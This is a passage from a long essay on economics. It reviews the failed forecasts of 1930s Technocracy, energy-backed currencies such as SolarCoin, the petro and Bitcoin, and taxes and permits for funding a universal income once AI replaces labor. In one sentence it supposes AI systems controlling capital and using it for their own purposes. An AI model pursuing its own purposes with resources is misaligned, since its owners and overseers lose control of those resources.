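| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
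| The price system may fail as early as 1937 | 1935 | A sharp recession began that year, but no collapse |
| It will collapse by 1940 | 1936 | Unemployment was still about 15%, but output had passed its 1929 level |
| It will reach its limit around 1943 | 1938 | Unemployment was below 2% |

The last forecast comes from an official pamphlet that Temple (1944) quotes in *Technocracy*. Temple was a Marxist and wrote to discredit the movement, but the quotation is specific and the forecast date had just passed when Temple wrote. According to TIME's *Science* pages, Scott also expected every depression to be worse than the one before, but no American slump since the 1930s has been as severe.

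The Technocrats' excuse was that the war had rescued the price system. This has some merit, because many economists also credit war spending with ending the Depression. But it does not explain why the price system survived 1937, when the United States was at peace. The Technocrats had also warned that mass unemployment would return when the war orders stopped, but the unemployment rate stayed below 4% from 1946 to 1948.

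Their claim about work also proved wrong. "Technology has swept away the human worker," Scott wrote in *Harper's* in January 1933. The cover of *The Technocrats Magazine* (1933), a popular title capitalizing on the craze, carried a warning of 30 million people out of work that year, but the actual number was about 13 million. Between 1933 and 1943, the number of Americans in civilian jobs rose from about 39 million to about 54 million, while some nine million more served in the armed forces.

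One of Scott's examples suggests how he went wrong. He described a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with two workers, but he counted only the people on the machine. Temple points out that it also needed 35 trucks in constant attendance and a large gang of laborers building feeder lanes.

Hubbert later made a much better forecast. His link with Technocracy helped end his wartime government job early, and he moved to the oil company Shell. In 1956 he calculated that US oil production would peak in about 1965 if the country's fields eventually yielded 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if they yielded 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970, although shale drilling raised it above that level almost half a century later. Both men reasoned from physical limits to growth, but Hubbert stated the total yield on which his date depended, so others could check his forecast and see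 what would change it.

### Would anyone vote?

Scott insisted that the word technocracy had "no connotation of dictatorship by the technician", but the organization's textbook made this hard to believe. In the second part of the Marxist critique, Temple (1944) describes the textbook's plan to put a director at the head of each industry and social service. There would be no elections or parliament, and directors would hold office for life and answer only to the council of directors that had appointed them.

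The Technocrats replied that even democracies never put the fundamental questions to a vote, and that technical questions have right answers whatever the majority thinks. John Darvill, who led the remaining members in British Columbia, gave the example of airplane passengers, who do not vote on who should fly the plane.

He had a point about a large class of questions. Voting can't determine which of three tires takes the least energy per mile. But passengers do choose where they are going, and they can avoid an airline whose planes crash. The energy budget involved both technical questions and choices about what to aim for. Engineers can calculate how much energy a new hospital would use, but they can't determine by measurement whether to build it or to give every adult a slightly larger share of consumer goods. Under the Technocrats' plan, the directors would decide, and the public could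 not remove them. Today's members would allow referendums on nontechnical matters, which is a real concession, but someone would still have to decide which matters those are.

In 1937, an editorial in the movement's Vancouver magazine estimated that about 3% of the continent's people were intelligent enough to become Technocrats. Temple called the program fascist. Scott called himself an enemy of fascism, but his critics had grounds for the charge because Total Conscription would have abolished state and local government and shut down foreign-language newspapers.

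This objection applies to Scott's government more than to the certificate. Loeb saw no need to change the political system, and thought that a department under elected politicians could do the job. A parliament could vote on the energy budget every two years, as it now votes on taxes and spending, and still give everyone an equal share of what was left.

### Why the movement failed

Historians and critics have blamed Scott, the New Deal, the wartime recovery and the Technocrats' own ideas. These explanations fit different moments.

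The press and the engineers had already turned away from Technocracy when Franklin Roosevelt took office on March 4, 1933, seven weeks after the Hotel Pierre speech. Technocracy Inc. then grew for most of the New Deal years. This history conflicts with the common view, reported by Argyle, that interest faded as the New Deal put people back to work. Roosevelt's programs did draw away people like Loeb, who were willing to work with a government.

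Scott's failings better explain the collapse of January 1933 and the split of 1948. But even a better speaker at the Hotel Pierre could not have explained how the Technocrats meant to come to power, because they had no plan for it. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes their rapid decline to their failure to reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy. The history of Social Credit supports this. Adair considers its theories no more rational than Technocracy's, but it ran for office and won the government of Alberta in 1935 despite its strange economics. Scott would not seek votes and had no other way to gain power.

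Full employment probably explains why the movement never recovered. The Vancouver section still held 221 public meetings in 1946, when many people expected the Depression to return. As the postwar boom went on, people with steady jobs became harder to persuade that machines had abolished work.

These reasons explain why people did not follow Scott, but they are little guide to how the certificate would have worked. Nobody found out whether accountants could calculate the energy used to make every pair of shoes, or whether enough people would turn up for work when their income did not depend on it. The failed forecasts show that the conditions for which the Technocrats designed the scheme had not arrived by 1943, but not that the scheme would fail under those conditions. A trial in one town might have settled some of this cheaply, but Fezer's rule against dependent regions excluded almost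 every town, and the Technocrats waited for a chance to run the scheme across a whole continent.

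## The case for money backed by energy

While the Technocrats waited for the price system to collapse, other reformers wanted to keep it and back its money with energy. People would still earn wages, pay prices and own property, and the money would circulate from hand to hand, unlike energy certificates. The reformers objected that governments and banks can create conventional money at almost no cost, and that everyone already holding money loses when they do. They considered energy a sounder basis for money because nobody can produce a kilowatt-hour at almost no cost.

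### Redemption, issuance and indexation

Money can be linked to energy in three quite different ways. An imaginary island illustrates them. Its power company produces 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, or 120 million a year, and sells them for 10 cents each. The islanders hold 12 million units of energy money, one for every 10 kilowatt-hours of annual output. A year later, more expensive fuel has doubled the price of electricity to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but output hasn't changed.

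Under *redemption*, the power company promises ten kilowatt-hours to anyone who hands in a note. The note is worth about $1 at first, because if it sold for 80 cents, people would buy it to pay their electricity bills. A year later it is worth about $2 for the same reason. The company needs only electricity to redeem the notes, but it can't redeem them all at once. They are a claim on a year's output, so if every holder turned up in January, the company could serve only one in twelve that month.

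Under *issuance*, the producer receives a new coin for every ten kilowatt-hours it generates, and nobody promises to redeem the coin for anything. If the islanders want to hold $12 million worth of coins, the 12 million coins from the first year are worth $1 each. The second year's output adds another 12 million. If the islanders still want only $12 million worth, each coin falls to 50 cents and buys two and a half kilowatt-hours, a quarter of the energy the producer generated to receive it.

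Under *indexation*, the issuer promises to pay, in dollars, the market price of ten kilowatt-hours for each unit. The holder does as well as under redemption. But the issuer, which sold 12 million units for $12 million, now owes $24 million. It can pay only if its investments have risen with the price of electricity.

| | Redemption | Issuance | Indexation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to the holder | Ten kilowatt-hours | None | The dollar price of ten kilowatt-hours |
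| Value when electricity costs 10 cents | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Value a year later, at 20 cents | $2 | $0.50 | $2, if the issuer can pay |
| First owner of a new unit | Whoever buys it from the power company or works for it | The electricity producer | Whoever buys it from the issuer |

### Proposals since 1921

In December 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford and the inventor Thomas Edison visited Muscle Shoals, where the government had left a huge dam unfinished after the First World War. Ford, who was bidding for the site, told the New York Tribune that energy should replace gold as the basis of money, with a dollar equal to a certain amount of energy exerted for an hour. He thought bankers caused wars through their control of gold, a belief connected to the antisemitic campaign his newspaper was running.

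Two days later, in the New York Times, Edison argued that the government could pay for the dam by printing $30 million in currency instead of selling $30 million in bonds, because the same national credit backed both and currency carried no interest. The government would later retire the notes with the dam's earnings. The notes would have been ordinary dollars, not redeemable for electricity. Ford withdrew his bid in 1924, and the government never printed them.

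Frederick Soddy, who often appears in histories of energy money, used energy to explain what wealth is but did not propose a currency backed by it. In *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926) he argued that real wealth, such as machines and cattle, comes from a flow of energy and wears out, while debts grow by compound interest without any physical limit. A debt of £100 at 5% becomes £1,147 in fifty years. He wanted only the state to create money. Banks would have to hold a pound of state money for every pound in customers' checking accounts, and a statistical office would add or withdraw money to keep an index of ordinary prices steady.

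The American designer Buckminster Fuller wanted a worldwide electricity grid and a common system of accounts in units of energy. In *Critical Path* (1981) he reported an estimate that the heat and pressure that made a gallon of oil would cost more than a million dollars at household electricity rates. Since most commuters burned gasoline to reach jobs he considered useless, he concluded that paying them to stay at home would be cheaper. The estimate doesn't support this conclusion, because nobody could have used that ancient heat for anything else, so we can't use its quantity to judge what a gallon is worth now.

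A more practical scheme, by the Australian finance writer Shann Turnbull, appears in *Building Sustainable Communities* (1989). The owners of a local wind or water generator would pay for it by issuing notes redeemable for a stated number of kilowatt-hours on a stated future date, and the notes could circulate until then. Setting the dates in advance helps with the island's January problem because the owners can match them to the power they expect to produce.

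The economist Richard Douthwaite tied money to the right to burn fossil fuel. Under the plan in *The Ecology of Money* (1999), an international body would give governments tradable emission rights, with allocations moving over time toward equal amounts per person. It would also issue them a new world currency, the ebcu, which they could use to buy extra rights. The body would cancel any ebcus it received for those rights, so burning more fuel would leave less money in the world. Unlike most energy-money plans, this one included a rule, based on population, for who got the money.

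A more recent proposal ties the quantity of money to power stations themselves. Fernandes (2017), in *Some Physics Notions on Monetary Standard*, points out that gold has no physical property that makes it valuable above other elements, only a long tradition, while energy can do work. He would have the authorities issue money according to a country's capacity to supply energy:

M = Σ cₙ⟨εₙ⟩

Here M is the total amount of money, ⟨εₙ⟩ is the average supply capacity of energy source n over a suitable period, and cₙ is the amount of money the authorities issue for each unit of that capacity. On the island, issuing one unit of money for every ten kilowatt-hours of yearly capacity gives 12 million units, and the total stays there until someone builds another plant. Issuing one unit for every ten kilowatt-hours *produced* would instead add 12 million units each year from the same plants.

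Capacity can also shrink. If the island closed a plant that supplied a quarter of its power, three million units would have to disappear unless new plants replaced it, and their holders would presumably object. Fernandes derives the condition that other sources must grow enough to offset the loss, but leaves open how to control inflation.

### What became of the attempts

SolarCoin, launched in 2014, is the clearest trial of issuing money for energy production. Its founders offered solar panel owners one coin for every megawatt-hour they generated, and planned to reward 97,500 terawatt-hours over forty years. Their original 2011 proposal was for a currency backed by delivered electricity, but nobody promised to redeem SolarCoins for power. The coin's price rose above a dollar in the cryptocurrency boom of early 2018 and had fallen back to a few cents by the following year. At a wholesale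 price of $50 a megawatt-hour, a coin worth four cents buys less than a thousandth of the electricity that earned it. A bonus that small makes no difference to an owner deciding whether to install another panel.

Venezuela's petro was closer to indexation. Nicolás Maduro's government began selling it in February 2018 and said that a barrel of oil in the ground backed each token. Holders could not exchange a token for the barrel, but the government promised to accept petros for taxes and fees at a rate based on the price of oil. Within a month of the first sales, the United States barred Americans from buying the petro. Reuters reporters who visited the oilfield that August found little sign of the activity needed to extract the oil.

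The petro also briefly set Venezuela's minimum wage. In August 2018 Maduro fixed the monthly minimum at half a petro, or $30 at the official value. But employers paid it in bolívars, at a rate the government chose, and hyperinflation soon cut it to a few dollars. Venezuela shut the petro down in January 2024. Its failure is poor evidence against oil as an anchor, because the government never let anyone redeem petros for oil. It is better evidence that a government can announce an anchor without limiting itself.

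Maxwell Murialdo and Jonathan Belof, two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, tried to design a coin that would need no such trust. In their 2022 paper, a user would put in about a kilowatt-hour of electricity plus a fee to create one "E-Stablecoin", and anyone could later destroy the coin to get a kilowatt-hour out. This is difficult when the two people live on different continents. An ordinary utility could deliver the power, but then holders would have to trust the utility.

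Murialdo and Belof draw their answer from the physics of information. An "information engine" uses information about the random motion of molecules to extract work from heat, so in principle sending data can move usable energy. At room temperature, however, each bit yields at most about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) would take roughly 10²⁷ bits, far more than all the data stored in the world. Murialdo and Belof presented the coin as a theoretical design and acknowledged that such engines would have to become much faster and larger.

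### Spending energy is not storing it

Many people describe Bitcoin as energy money. In November 2025, Elon Musk told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that it was "based on energy", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. Bitcoin's computers, called miners, compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared record and receives new coins. The competition uses a great deal of electricity, which protects the record because anyone who wanted to rewrite it would have to outspend the honest miners.

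The Bitcoin network releases about 450 new coins a day. If miners use 450 million kilowatt-hours a day, which is in the range of recent estimates, each coin takes about a million kilowatt-hours. But a coin's owner can't get that electricity back. The machines have turned it into heat, and no power company has promised to supply more in exchange for a coin. An owner who wants electricity has to sell the coin for whatever buyers will pay and then buy power.

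The energy cost of mining Bitcoin doesn't set a minimum price for it. If the price halves, miners with high electricity bills switch off their machines. The software then makes the puzzle easier, and the remaining machines produce the same 450 or so coins a day with less energy. The price of Bitcoin largely determines how much energy miners use. The software also limits the total supply to 21 million coins, regardless of how much electricity miners use.

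### How much an anchor can do

The best argument for backing money with energy is that ordinary people can check on the issuer by redeeming their notes. A company that prints notes for more power than it can supply will eventually have to refuse someone. Almost every household uses electricity, so a holder could test a note by paying a bill with it, whereas few people who held gold-backed money had any use for a bar of gold. The reserve would also be a working power station instead of metal in a vault.

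History offers some support for such a check. Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, recall that the Roman denarius was 98% silver in the early Empire and 5% by the year 260. But they also describe the jiaozi of Sichuan, a paper note from about a thousand years ago that merchants backed fully with iron coins. The imperial government took it over, kept only part of the reserve, and ended up with hyperinflation. Iron, like energy, could not be created at will, but the government could still print more notes than it had iron to back. The supply of energy is physically limited, but only a court or a competing issuer can make the issuer of a note respect that limit.

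Energy also has practical disadvantages compared with gold. Lin and Lin suggest that a family should be able to store a year's income at home in whatever backs the currency. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an income of $60,000 equals 600,000 kilowatt-hours, which would fill more than 40,000 household batteries of 13.5 kilowatt-hours each, while the same value in gold fits in a pocket. Lin and Lin add that power is costly to send over long distances and that national grids are often incompatible, so a note from one country may be useless in another. They are promoting a rival, a metal-backed currency that shrinks over time to cover the cost of storage, but their objections don't depend on that proposal.

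Because electricity is hard to store and move, its price depends on the place and the hour. During the winter storm of February 2021, the wholesale price in Texas reached the legal maximum of $9 a kilowatt-hour, several hundred times its usual level. On windy nights it can fall below zero. An issuer could smooth out these swings by promising power at a fixed place, spread evenly over a year, but slower changes would remain. On the island, a baker who borrows 1,000 notes when a loaf costs $4 has to sell 250 loaves to repay the loan. If the price of electricity then doubles while bread stays at $4, the value of each note doubles to $2, and the baker has to sell 500 loaves.

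The opposite risk matters more if AI and robots make energy cheap. Notes for ten kilowatt-hours would then lose value as fast as electricity did, and savers would suffer the inflation that the anchor was supposed to prevent. Kamath asked Musk how energy could store wealth if satellites can collect more solar energy than anyone can use. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, only "accumulate numbers" in a database that influence what other people do. He may be right, but then one of the main reasons for wanting an anchor is gone. Energy would hold its value better if it stayed scarce while labor became cheap, as Korinek expects. Even then, other prices might not follow energy costs.

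Another objection applies mainly to issuance. Whoever receives new money first can spend it on other people's goods, so issuing a coin for each unit of energy subsidizes energy producers. Fernandes doubts that they would build too many plants to collect the subsidy, because plants take years to build and extra power would lower the price of electricity. That argument holds only if the new coins are worth little compared with the income from selling power. If a plant earned $5 million a year from electricity and $20 million in new coins, its owners would build another even if nobody wanted the power.

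### Musk's "wattage and tonnage"

Musk has connected energy, AI and the end of money in several interviews. He told Kamath that energy was "the true currency" because no legislature can create more of it by passing a law. In a Moonshots podcast published on January 6, 2026, he predicted that "the future currency will essentially just be wattage" (The Singju Post, 2026). He made his best-known remark on March 11 (Wallstreetcn, *Elon Musk's latest interview*, 2026) at a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He said he expected AI to eventually stop using human currency and care only about power and mass, "wattage and tonnage" (Moonshots, *Elon Musk*, 2026). In October he again expected physical quantities to replace official currencies as the measure of value, according to a Chinese summary (虎嗅网, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, 2026).

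He had explained his reasoning to Kamath. He sees money as a database for allocating labor. Once robots can mine materials and build chips, solar panels and more robots, he expects them to form a closed loop that needs no human labor and so no human money. Only shortages of energy or matter would limit that loop.

This account plausibly describes what such an industry would need, but it doesn't explain how the industry would choose between options. If one factory design uses more power and another uses more steel, deciding which is better requires a rate of exchange between power and steel, which is a price. A single AI in charge of everything could calculate that price internally, but several AIs with different owners would have to trade, and would probably use some means of payment. Lin and Lin report that AI agents now settle most of their transactions in digital tokens backed by US dollars.

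Musk proposed paying people by government check, not in watts. On X in April 2026, he called for "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI, in a post that Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces. He repeated the idea in July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, where he also predicted that "money won't matter in 2036" because people want money to buy goods and services, and robots will supply more of both than anyone can consume. Until then, he said, the Treasury should send checks. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor, objected that this would cause inflation, he replied that inflation is just the ratio of money to goods, and that output would grow faster than the money supply.

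A rough calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose the Treasury creates $50,000 a year for each of about 270 million American adults, adding $13.5 trillion a year to a money supply of about $23 trillion. Suppose also that output grows by 26% a year, the rate that would fulfill Musk's March forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years. If people spend money as quickly as before, prices move in proportion to the money supply divided by output. Prices are 26% higher after one year and about 38% higher after three. They then fall as output catches up, and after seven years they are almost back where they started and still falling. If output grew by only 4% a year, prices would more than quadruple in ten years.

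So the checks need not cause lasting inflation if the boom comes, but they would if the Treasury sent them first and the boom came late or not at all. The Treasury could tax some of the money back, but taxpayers would then be paying for part of the income. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a longtime advocate of UBI, calls the prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, the Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal expects AI to create new jobs, doubts that output will grow faster than the money supply, and thinks the payments would bankrupt any government that tried them. Reason agrees with Musk that AI will push prices down but still opposes the checks.

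Musk presents AI as the way out of America's debt crisis, but falling prices would make existing debts heavier in real terms, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in February. Bitcoin's supporters have taken up his warnings about the dollar, but Colliander (2026) notes in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* that a currency with a fixed supply would make prices fall further as output grew.

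The prediction that money won't matter also depends on robots being able to make everything people want to buy. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy has made Bitcoin central to its business, accepts that necessities may become almost free. But he said in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in August that "everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house". Saylor has an interest in money continuing to matter, but he is right about the houses, which pose the same problem as the lakeside cabins that the Technocrats' energy prices could not ration.

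### Who would get the money

The investor Vinod Khosla replied to Musk that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". According to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his point is that producing abundance and distributing it are separate problems, and solving one does not guarantee solving the other. *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an earlier interview in which the economist Ioana Marinescu worries that people who have grown rich from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

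Energy backing doesn't resolve either of them. If machines replaced the island's bakers, the power company's owners would have plenty of notes, but the bakers would no longer earn any. To give the bakers an income, the islanders would need a separate rule, such as Douthwaite's allocation by population, and that rule would work just as well in dollars.

A sound monetary anchor does little for people without an income, as the United States saw during the Great Depression. From 1929 until early 1933, Americans could still exchange dollars for gold at a fixed rate, and prices fell by about a quarter, so each dollar bought more. This was little help to the millions who had lost their jobs and had no income.

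## The case for taxing capital and paying everyone in ordinary money

If people are short of income but their money is sound, a government can leave the currency alone, tax the income that has moved from workers to owners, and pay it out in dollars. Growiec and colleagues surveyed the main proposals for sharing income once AI does most work, and none of them needs a new currency. Some already have prominent backers. OpenAI called for robot taxes in April 2026 (Cabili, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, 2026). Two weeks later Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed direct payments to Americans (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

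The difficulty is choosing what to tax. Rich countries rely most heavily on taxing wages, which is the income that would disappear.

### Why hardware would end up with the income

Growiec and colleagues divide production into hardware and thinking. Hardware, K, means all physical capital, including buildings, vehicles, chips and robots. Thinking, S, means the instructions that tell the hardware what to do, and it can come from people (H) or from AI software:

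Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

A warehouse full of robots moves no boxes without instructions, and instructions move no boxes without robots. Adding more of one input therefore helps less and less unless the other grows too. One form of the model captures this as

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

where α sets the weight of hardware. When θ is below zero, the scarcer input collects a larger share of the income.

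As long as AI is only a tool, or some essential tasks still need a person, human thinking is the scarce input and workers keep a stable share of income, however good the software becomes. Once AI can do every essential task, hardware limits output instead, because a company can copy software onto any suitable machine in moments, while chips and robots take time and materials to build. Hardware's share of income then tends toward 100 percent.

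Suppose α is 0.4 and θ is −1, so that Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6/S). The economy has 100 units of hardware, people supply 100 units of thinking, and one unit of AI thinking can replace one unit of human thinking.

| Thinking (people + AI) | Output | Hardware's share | AI software's share | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0 | 100 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 + 200 | 167 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 100 + 1,250 | 225 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
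| 100 + 9,900 | 246 | 98.5% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

Output can never pass 250 in this economy, however clever the software gets, unless somebody builds more hardware.

Restrepo (2025) uses a different model but reaches a similar result for workers. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and labor's share of income falls to zero.

The result for hardware is less secure than the result for labor. It requires thinking to keep growing faster than hardware. But Growiec and colleagues assume that the two eventually grow at the same rate, and under their formula the shares would then stop changing. The result also requires that the owners of each input earn roughly what it contributes, so a software company with a monopoly could keep more than the table shows.

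### A payment of 20 out of 100

Suppose national output is 100 and the government wants to pay a UBI that costs 20. If owners of capital receive 40 and workers 60, a tax on capital income alone would have to be 50%, while a tax on wages alone would have to be 33%. If AI raises the capital share to 90, the required capital tax falls to about 22%. The wage tax would have to be 200%, which is impossible, even if workers get all of the remaining 10 and AI software gets nothing.

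Even a wage tax below 100% would run out of wages to tax, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a wage tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − a) / (1 + ε(1 − a))

Here a is the capital share and ε measures how strongly hours worked respond to take-home pay. If a 10% cut in take-home pay makes people work about 5% less, ε is 0.5. At that value, the maximum is 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, but only 9.5% when it is 90%. That 9.5% is less than half of what the UBI needs.

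A 22% capital tax would cover only the UBI, and the government also has to fund its existing programs. Korinek and Lockwood put US taxes at about 25% of output. Raising 25 for those programs and 20 for the UBI would require a 50% tax on capital income of 90. Some of that 90 also has to replace worn-out machines and AI chips, which go out of date quickly. If replacement takes 30, only 60 is left to tax, and the rate rises to 75%.

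Automation may not make it easier for governments to pay for their existing spending, either. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output. It also finds that AI is unlikely to ease the pressure on European budgets, because much depends on how far governments expand labor-intensive public services as the economy grows.

A 22% tax would also leave incomes far from equal. Two owners whose capital incomes differ by $100,000 before the tax would still differ by $78,000 after it, and the UBI adds the same amount to both. The UBI also has to grow with the economy. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and the UBI stays at 20, it falls from a fifth of output to a tenth. Growiec and colleagues would therefore tie the UBI to capital income, though they expect owners to lobby against that.

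### Taxing what people buy

While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax rather than a capital tax, because a consumption tax does not penalize saving.

Suppose someone has $100 that earns 10% a year. Without any tax, they can spend $100 now or $259 in ten years. A 25% sales tax reduces what they can buy to $80 worth of goods now or $207 worth in ten years, so waiting still multiplies their purchases by 2.59. A 50% tax on capital income doesn't reduce the $100 if they spend it now, but it cuts the yearly return to 5%, so they have only $163 after ten years. This gives them less reason to save, and the economy ends up with fewer machines.

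A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25% sales tax takes a fifth of the purchasing power of both wages and existing wealth, and owners of old fortunes pay it when they spend them. In a model economy with no labor at all, Korinek and Lockwood find that a government could bring consumption as close to equal as it liked by raising the tax and sharing out the proceeds. They don't recommend this literally. At very high rates, people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves at home. If the consumption tax cannot go high enough, their theory supports some tax on capital too.

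The case against taxing the normal return to capital also assumes that everyone can save and borrow freely. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that other specialists, Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, recommend taxing capital income, including the normal return.

Consumption is about two-thirds of US income, so raising 20 from an output of 100 would require a sales tax of about 30%. UBI recipients would pay the tax too, so their 20 would buy goods worth only about 15 before tax. Poorer households usually spend more of their income than richer ones, so the tax takes a larger share of their income, although an equal payment to everyone can more than make up for it.

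The larger danger is that AI's owners, a few people who already have everything they want, might spend very little and reinvest nearly all their profits in more chips. If consumption fell to 25 out of 100, the same UBI would require an 80% sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood also consider AI systems that control capital and use it for their own purposes, which a sales tax would not reach. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing tree, since cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. Other plausible assumptions raise the tax to about 11%.

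Growiec and colleagues accept the consumption tax for the transition but expect it to reduce inequality less than a tax on capital. Korinek and Lockwood model how saving responds to taxes, whereas Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences open, so their ranking of taxes by effect on inequality can't account for how much each tax would slow growth.

### Taxing AI by the token

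AI companies usually bill for text by the *token*, a chunk that may be a short word or part of a longer one. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on that bill. At 10%, a company that charges $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so Argentina would earn revenue when its residents use a model running in Virginia. Only companies above a certain revenue would pay.

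To check how many tokens are used, Irwin and colleagues would first have the cloud company that runs the model keep its own record. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, as Norway has done to limit tax evasion. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside. They acknowledge that only the last resort would work today, because a company can hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. A business that runs a free model on its own chips sends nobody a bill, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses. This would bring the token tax close to a tax on hardware.

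One of their arguments for the tax is that governments now tax a human worker more heavily than the software that replaces one. But they would exempt AI that businesses use in production, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced 500 clerks with AI would owe no token tax, so its incentive to replace them would remain. The tax would fall mainly on people using chatbots at home, which makes it a small part of a general consumption tax.

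Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from any tax on AI software to fade because the price of thinking falls faster than its use grows, as the table shows. A 10% tax on the software's income would raise 3.7 when AI supplies 200 units of thinking but only 0.4 when it supplies 9,900, although output grows by almost half in between. If people remain essential for some tasks, software's share of income still shrinks in the long run, because the income then goes to the scarce workers and to hardware.

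The design of the tax could change this result. The bill for a token covers chips and electricity as well as software, so a surcharge on the whole bill would partly tax hardware, and that part need not fade. Monopoly could also change the result. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for Britain. In that simulation, competition drives the return on robots down to the ordinary level, and the lasting surplus goes to whoever owns the AI's intellectual property. That surplus can be taxed through a levy on AI revenue but not through a robot tax.

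Which of them is right depends on competition among AI companies. If several firms sell equally good models, none can charge much more than cost, and software earns little that a government could tax. If one firm stays ahead, it can keep a large rent while its lead lasts. A government could also promote competition until that rent disappeared. Customers would then pay lower prices, but the government would have no revenue from the rent to pay for a UBI.

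### Land and electricity

Land is the classic example of a good thing to tax, because nobody can move it abroad and taxing it does not reduce the supply. In the invented town, cheaper machines doubled the income of those who owned the buildings and land. A tax on the land's part of that gain would not have reduced the number of machines in the town. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots and datasets that nobody can copy.

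Natural resources are currently too small a tax base to fund the UBI. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that they earn less than 5% of national income, a share that has hardly changed over time. Taxing away all of that income would cover less than a quarter of the UBI's cost. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a site from the value of what the owner has built on it. The share might grow if machines became plentiful while good sites stayed scarce, but nobody knows how soon.

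An electricity tax on machines is the modern policy closest to the Technocrats' energy accounting. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, added electricity and automation to a standard model of economic growth. They found that if robots and AI use more electricity than older kinds of capital, an electricity tax works like a robot tax, shifting investment back toward the older kinds. Its main advantage is that it is easy to collect, because utilities already meter electricity use, whereas a direct robot tax would require officials to decide whether things like dishwashers and spreadsheets count as robots.

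The Technocrats wanted to count energy to price goods and set everyone's share. Under this tax, electricity use only determines how much a company owes, and the government pays people in dollars. That avoids having to price lakeside cabins in kilowatt-hours. But electricity use is a poor measure of how much a company can afford to pay. An aluminum smelter uses a lot of electricity to make a cheap metal, while a data center might earn many times as much per kilowatt-hour by drafting contracts. A tax per kilowatt-hour would tax both at the same rate. It would also collect less from each task as chips became more efficient.

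The revenue might be modest, too. If AI and robots used a trillion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of current US electricity use, a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $50 billion a year, or about $185 for each American adult.

### Selling permits to build machines

A government could make companies buy permission to build machines instead of taxing the machines that already exist. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario it published in July 2026, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, governments confine AI-run industry to special zones and limit the production of chips and robots. They auction tradable permits, and the US government pays out most of the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend".

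The dividend starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Adults outside the United States and China receive an average of $1,200 a year at first. The 2032 payment to Americans alone would cost about $12 trillion, more than a third of current US output, and the 2035 payment would cost about eight times current output. The plan can afford these payments only because the economy it describes grows very fast, by around 85% in 2032–33 according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. In that scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

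Permits are valuable because the limit keeps machines scarce. When a machine costs $50 a day, the invented town uses 1,500 of them, and workers earn $50 a day. If the town allows only 300 machines, each brings in $100 a day, which is $50 more than it costs, so a company will pay up to $50 a day for a permit. The town can then collect $15,000 a day and give each of its 100 workers $150. With a wage of $100, each worker receives $250 a day, more than they earned before the machines arrived.

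However, the limit reduces what the town has to share each day, after paying for the machines, from $85,000 to $65,000. Without the limit, a 25% tax on the income of the building and land owners would give each worker the same $250 and leave the owners with $60,000 instead of $40,000. Permits are therefore an expensive way to raise money if money is the only aim. The AI Futures Project wants the limit mainly to slow AI down until people can control it, and the dividend distributes the money that the resulting scarcity brings in. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits for another purpose, to encourage companies to use less computing power.

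Growiec and colleagues treat permits as roughly equivalent to a capital tax that pays for a UBI, but harder to evade because a company has to pay before it builds. This advantage depends on inspectors watching the zones closely.

### Capital flight, evasion and slower investment

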